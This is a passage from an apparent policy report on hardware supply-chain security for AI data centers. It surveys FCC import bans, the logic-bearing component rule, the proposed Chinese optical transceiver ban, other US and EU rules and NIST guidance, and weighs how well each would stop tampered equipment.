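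Checking the chips would be very hard. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that concluded no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Baker and colleagues write that if the designer is also suspect, inspectors have to show both that the chip matches its design and that the design contains no backdoor. Replacing 4 million insecure accelerators, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centers in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

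Baker and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on chips from different suppliers. A backdoor that changes the result on one chip would then show up as a disagreement, unless the suppliers had coordinated. Untampered chips of different designs round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to allow small differences and could miss small errors. The comparison also can't detect a backdoor that copies data without changing the result.

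They also propose that the inspecting state supply and run the computers, while the inspected state guards the room around them and limits what leaves it. The inspected state then wouldn't need to trust the chips with its secrets, just as an AI company doesn't need to trust accelerators it can't inspect if it caps what leaves them. The inspecting state would still have to trust its own supplier for correct results.

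Cankaya and colleagues apply a similar idea to the gateway. They use passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fiber without a processor, so that each side can check what the other's equipment sends. This removes the need for a processor that both sides trust, but they assume someone is watching the site for hidden radios and extra cables.

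## What do laws and standards require?

American law mostly restricts who may sell new equipment and does little to make data centers check the equipment they receive. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, points out that AI data centers aren't one of the 16 sectors the government treats as critical infrastructure, so no single agency is responsible for their security. The most active regulator is the FCC, which mainly oversees radio, television and telephone networks.

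### How the Covered List works

Almost every electronic device gives off some radio energy, even if it contains no radio. A manufacturer therefore usually needs FCC authorization before it can import a new model or sell it in the United States. Since 2022 the FCC's rules have barred it from authorizing anything on the Covered List. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the agency can add a product to the list only after Congress or a national security body determines that the product poses an unacceptable risk.

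The first version of the list, in March 2021, named equipment from five Chinese companies. The ban covers all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but covers equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua only for certain uses, such as guarding government buildings.

In December 2025 the FCC began adding whole classes of foreign-made goods, whoever makes them. The law firm Pillsbury calls these bans "entity-neutral".

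| Date | Foreign-made goods added | What they include in an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drones and their critical components | Almost nothing |
| March 2026 | Consumer routers | Almost nothing |
| July 2026 | Grid-connected inverters that can communicate remotely | Probably on-site solar panels and batteries that can feed the grid |
| July 2026 | Advanced robots | Possibly robots that patrol or move equipment |

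The router ban excludes products made exclusively for industrial, enterprise or military use, according to FCC guidance reported by Mondaq, a legal news site. It therefore doesn't affect the switches in an AI cluster. A covered inverter must work in parallel with the grid and sometimes send power back to it, according to the definition quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. An ordinary UPS only takes power from the grid, so it probably isn't covered.

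These bans apply only to new models. When the FCC added robots and inverters, it said that owners could keep using the ones they had and that retailers could keep selling models it had already authorized. It also said that the ban didn't affect purchases by the federal government.

The rules could also have made existing equipment less secure, because a manufacturer normally can't change a covered product after the FCC has authorized it, even through a firmware update. The FCC has waived that restriction until 2029 so that owners can still get security fixes.

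### The rule on logic-bearing components

Until recently, the FCC could authorize a device that contained a Huawei processor if another company made the device. It closed part of this gap in October 2025 by banning devices that contain listed companies' radio modules. The FCC adopted a broader rule in July 2026, which took effect on October 13. It must now refuse any device that contains a logic-bearing component from a listed company if it would refuse the same kind of device made by that company.

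A component is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and generates timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second, or if it generates and uses radio-frequency energy to process data. Nearly any digital chip qualifies. In the FCC's examples, baseboard management controllers (BMCs) count, and battery management systems and motor controllers probably do. Plain battery cells, bare motors, simple wiring and resistors don't count.

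The FCC chose 9,000 cycles per second because that is the lowest frequency at which it regulates interference, not because slower parts are safer. Purely analog parts fall outside the definition, so the circuits that Wang and colleagues added to sensors to make them give false readings might be exempt.

Industry groups objected that the term was too vague and that many of these chips have nothing to do with users' data. The FCC replied that a compromised encryption chip could be dangerous even if it didn't handle traffic, and could stay dormant for years. Some companies said tracing every part would be unworkable. The FCC answered that NIST already recommends hardware bills of materials, and that manufacturers should bear the cost because buyers can't inspect the chips themselves.

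The FCC's evidence is mostly about what is technically possible. For example, the FCC cites the malicious processor that Yang and colleagues built and AcidRain, malware that wiped satellite modems in Europe in 2022. But the attackers sent AcidRain through the operator's network to modems already in use. Neither example involves a company on the FCC's list tampering with its own components.

#### What the rule leaves out

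The rule doesn't cover firmware or other software from listed companies, although firmware is the easiest part of a server to alter. The FCC said the record had too little support for covering software and that it expected enforcement to be difficult. It also rejected, for now, a suggestion from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, to ban components from any company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, so a chip from an unlisted Chinese company is still allowed.

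Equipment the FCC has already authorized can stay on the market. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank that wanted the ban to cover every component from a listed company, says thousands of authorized devices containing such parts remain installed across the country.

The FCC's further proposals include mandatory bills of materials and a ban on all components from listed companies, according to Pillsbury. The FCC is also asking about listed companies' software and about authorizations that expire. Mandatory bills of materials would probably be the most useful of these to a data center, especially for its power and cooling equipment.

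#### The first enforcement

Legal 500 reports that on October 22, 2026, the FCC announced it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter from sale. Both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The FCC called the chip "dangerous", but it reportedly blocked the products because of who made the chip, not because a backdoor had been found.

The case also shows how hard it can be to comply. The Covered List includes the subsidiaries and affiliates of the companies it names, but there is no complete public list of the ones that make components. Huawei's 2023 filing, which it has never updated, didn't mention HiSilicon. A manufacturer that checked its suppliers against that filing would have missed the chip in the first products the FCC blocked.

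### Excluding Chinese test laboratories

Before the FCC certifies a device, a recognized laboratory has to test it. On December 1, 2028, the FCC will stop recognizing laboratories in mainland China and in other places that have no mutual recognition or reciprocal trade agreement with the United States, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing, Bans Chinese Labs* (2026). Laboratories in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the European Union still qualify. A company headquartered in one of those places can't avoid the rule by testing in mainland China.

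Products authorized before that date won't need new tests. Chinese laboratories can still do early development work, as long as the manufacturer doesn't rely on it in an application.

The FCC was concerned about the integrity of test results and about how many of the laboratories are in China. A dishonest laboratory could ignore a hidden cellular modem that transmitted during the test. But the tests mainly measure radio emissions, so even an honest laboratory wouldn't normally examine the circuits in a chip or compare its firmware with a clean copy. It also wouldn't detect tampering that happened after the test.

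Many computers don't need this certification, because their manufacturers can declare that the machines comply with the radio rules. The FCC is asking whether to apply the location limits to testing for those declarations too.

### The proposed transceiver ban

On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers. According to The Standard's version of the story, officials hoped to publish the ban by the end of the year, and it would take effect immediately. Three sources said the FCC would ban all new foreign models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. Officials wanted to avoid repeating their experience with Huawei, whose equipment was so widespread in American phone networks that removing it was slow, expensive and incomplete.

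The report set off a $19.1 billion sell-off in the shares of Chinese optical suppliers, according to the headline of Li's article. Stanciuc (2026) warned in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that large American cloud companies might pay for the ban, since Chinese companies supply most of these modules.

Officials may also have been discussing a wider ban, which would affect far more of a data center than one on transceivers. The Yeshiva World's *SECURITY CRACKDOWN*, published the same day and citing Reuters, says the restrictions could cover cooling fans, power meters and semiconductors, including subcomponents in products assembled outside China. It adds that officials hadn't finalized the list.

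This account is unconfirmed and may be garbled. It describes attempts to remove Chinese cooling equipment as slow, costly and incomplete, and The Standard's version describes the removal of Huawei's phone equipment in almost the same terms. The Standard mentions only transceivers as the target of the new measure.

#### Industry's objections

Microsoft and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, lobbied together against the transceiver ban. Tom's Hardware reported on November 10 that Microsoft had met White House science and national security officials, and that an industry group had warned that a ban could halt data center construction.

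Eight days later, Reuters reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco had joined Microsoft at a White House meeting earlier in the year. Their executives said companies could need up to a decade to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026).

Reuters doesn't explain the basis for the ten-year estimate, and large buyers of Chinese modules have an obvious reason to give a high one. A ban on only new models would also let them keep buying old ones, though these slower modules would become less useful each year as AI clusters move to faster links. Replacing most of the world's supply may not take a decade, but it would probably take several years.

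The companies also warned that China might retaliate by banning exports of indium phosphide, a material that American companies need for their own transceivers. China has required licenses to export it since February 2025 and could cut off supply by no longer issuing them. A measure meant to move production to American factories could then leave those factories short of material.

Three people told Reuters that the ban was still moving forward as of November 18, although the administration could yet shelve it. Shares in Coherent and Lumentum, the American manufacturers that stand to benefit, rose 2.2 and 1.5 percent.

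### Other American and European rules

The US Commerce Department has broader powers than the FCC. Under a 2019 executive order, it can block transactions in information and communications technology that have links to foreign adversaries. It used this authority to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. These powers can also cover software updates and remote maintenance, which would help stop a supplier from sending malicious firmware after the sale. But Commerce shelved its draft restriction on Chinese data center equipment in early 2026, and the FCC then took up the issue.

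Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from the five companies first named on the Covered List. It also bars them from hiring contractors that use this equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system. An AI company that sells to the government therefore can't use a Huawei switch this way, even in a data center that does no government work.

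The Pentagon also keeps a list of companies that it says have links to China's military. It added Innolight, the largest transceiver maker, in June 2026. The Pentagon can no longer sign contracts with listed companies, but private data centers can still buy from them. The Standard notes that a listing can signal tougher measures.

The European Union has left most decisions about particular suppliers to its member states. In 2020 it issued guidance asking them to restrict "high-risk" suppliers in 5G phone networks, but governments applied it unevenly. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding restrictions for mobile networks and a way to extend them to other critical sectors.

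Other European laws put duties on the operator or the AI developer. The NIS2 directive requires many data center operators to manage security risks from their direct suppliers. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. Neither law prescribes a way to check a server for tampering.

Since May 2025, Lithuania has restricted Chinese manufacturers' remote access to the control systems of larger solar, wind and battery installations. This lets owners keep the equipment they already have while removing one route a dishonest supplier could use to attack it. It wouldn't stop sabotage triggered by a timer in the firmware or through a hidden radio.

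### What NIST recommends

NIST's main guide to supply chain security is SP 800-161, revised in 2022. It applies to every kind of organization and has no special rules for AI. An organization first decides which suppliers and components matter most, then chooses from a catalogue of precautions. These include keeping provenance records, using tamper-evident packaging, inspecting components, and hiding an order's intended use from the supplier.

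The guide is one of the few documents here that deal directly with goods in transit. But it lets the organization decide how often and how thoroughly to inspect, so a company could follow it by opening every server or by looking at a few crates.

SP 800-161 is voluntary for private companies, but some federal contracts already require it, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

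SP 800-239, the July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, deals specifically with AI data centers. It follows the 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the White House asked for technical standards for high-security sites. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the rush for AI hardware has created a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain", in which states may install backdoors or prepare sabotage.

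The draft leaves controls for the supply chain, power and cooling to a later initiative, for which it gives no date. Its hardware recommendations include roots of trust and confidential computing, which can help a buyer detect altered firmware but not a backdoor with a valid signature. The draft acknowledges that AI data center security has no established standards yet.

The law firm Wiley Rein expects the finished NIST guide to influence contracts, as earlier ones have. If it does, the choice to postpone covering the supply chain could matter for years, because a contractor could meet every requirement for its computing systems without checking where its pumps or servers had been before installation.

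### Would these rules have stopped tampering?

The table shows how well each rule addresses a shipment altered in transit, a maker that tampers with its own product, and a tampered part inside another company's product.

| Rule | Interdiction | Dishonest maker | Tampered subcomponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered List: named companies | No | Only if already listed | Not by itself |
| Covered List: whole classes | No | Yes, for new foreign-made models without an exemption | Partly; domestic products can contain foreign parts |
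| Logic-bearing component rule | No | Adds little | Yes, if it comes from a listed company and someone identifies it |
| Exclusion of Chinese laboratories | No | Very little | Very little |
| Proposed transceiver ban | No | Yes, for new Chinese modules | Unclear until the FCC publishes the text |
| Commerce Department's powers | No | Yes, if used | Yes, if used |
| Section 889 | No | Only for the five named companies, and only at federal agencies and their contractors | Only for those companies' parts, and only at federal agencies and their contractors |
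| Pentagon's list | No | Only for the Pentagon's own contracts | No |
| European rules in force | Little | Depends on the country and operator | Depends on the operator |
| SP 800-161 | Helps if the buyer inspects well | Little | Helps if the buyer knows what to look for |
| Draft SP 800-239 | Only through firmware checks | Little | Only through firmware checks |

None of the import bans would have stopped the NSA's interceptions, because the agency's staff opened and altered genuine Cisco equipment, which would have had the required approvals both before and after.

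A list of banned companies stops a dishonest maker only if someone already suspects it, so such a list would probably have omitted Crypto AG. A country that refused all foreign cipher machines would have avoided Crypto AG without knowing anything about its owners. This is a good security argument for banning whole classes of equipment, although a ban on foreign equipment doesn't protect against a dishonest company at home.

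The component rule works best against parts that a listed company sells under its own name. It wouldn't catch a chip like the one Bloomberg alleged was on Supermicro's boards, because a factory that adds a chip in secret won't list it in a bill of materials.

The bans also have large gaps. The FCC's class-wide bans so far don't cover servers, transformers or coolant distribution units, even though the American Security Project reports that American companies have started to buy liquid cooling technology from China.

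### Security policy or economic policy?

The class-wide bans are partly meant to bring manufacturing to the United States. LexBlog (2026), a network of legal blogs, explains that an inverter or robot counts as "foreign-produced" if it fails the government's Buy American test. Roughly, a product passes if it is made in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65 percent of its component costs.

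That test is poorly suited to finding backdoors. Suppose an inverter contains $1,000 of components, and its communication board costs $50. The manufacturer could buy the board and its firmware from China, spend up to another $299 on foreign parts, and still pass.

Foreign manufacturers can apply to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for an exemption. They have to disclose their ownership and suppliers, which is a reasonable security check. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they also have to submit a plan, with dates, for starting or expanding production in the United States. Such a plan is little evidence of whether the products they sell now are safe.

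Conventus Law, a legal publisher, likewise describes the bans as both a security tool and an incentive to manufacture in the United States, and notes that they can affect products from allied countries. A White House official declined to discuss the transceiver measure with Reuters but said recent FCC actions had led to thousands of jobs and billions of dollars of investment in American manufacturing.

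Part of the security case holds even if no one finds a backdoor. A company can easily evade a ban that names it by using a new brand or an obscure subsidiary, as HiSilicon's absence from Huawei's filing suggests. Refusing equipment before installation is also far cheaper than removing it later. Producing more transceivers domestically would make it harder for China to cut off supplies in a crisis.

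Security and industrial policy are probably both real motives, and the transceiver measure may show which is stronger. The ban will look mainly like a security measure if the FCC exempts Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers after reviewing their ownership and firmware, and more like industrial policy if they also have to build American factories. Replacing the Chinese modules will take longer if those factories are required.
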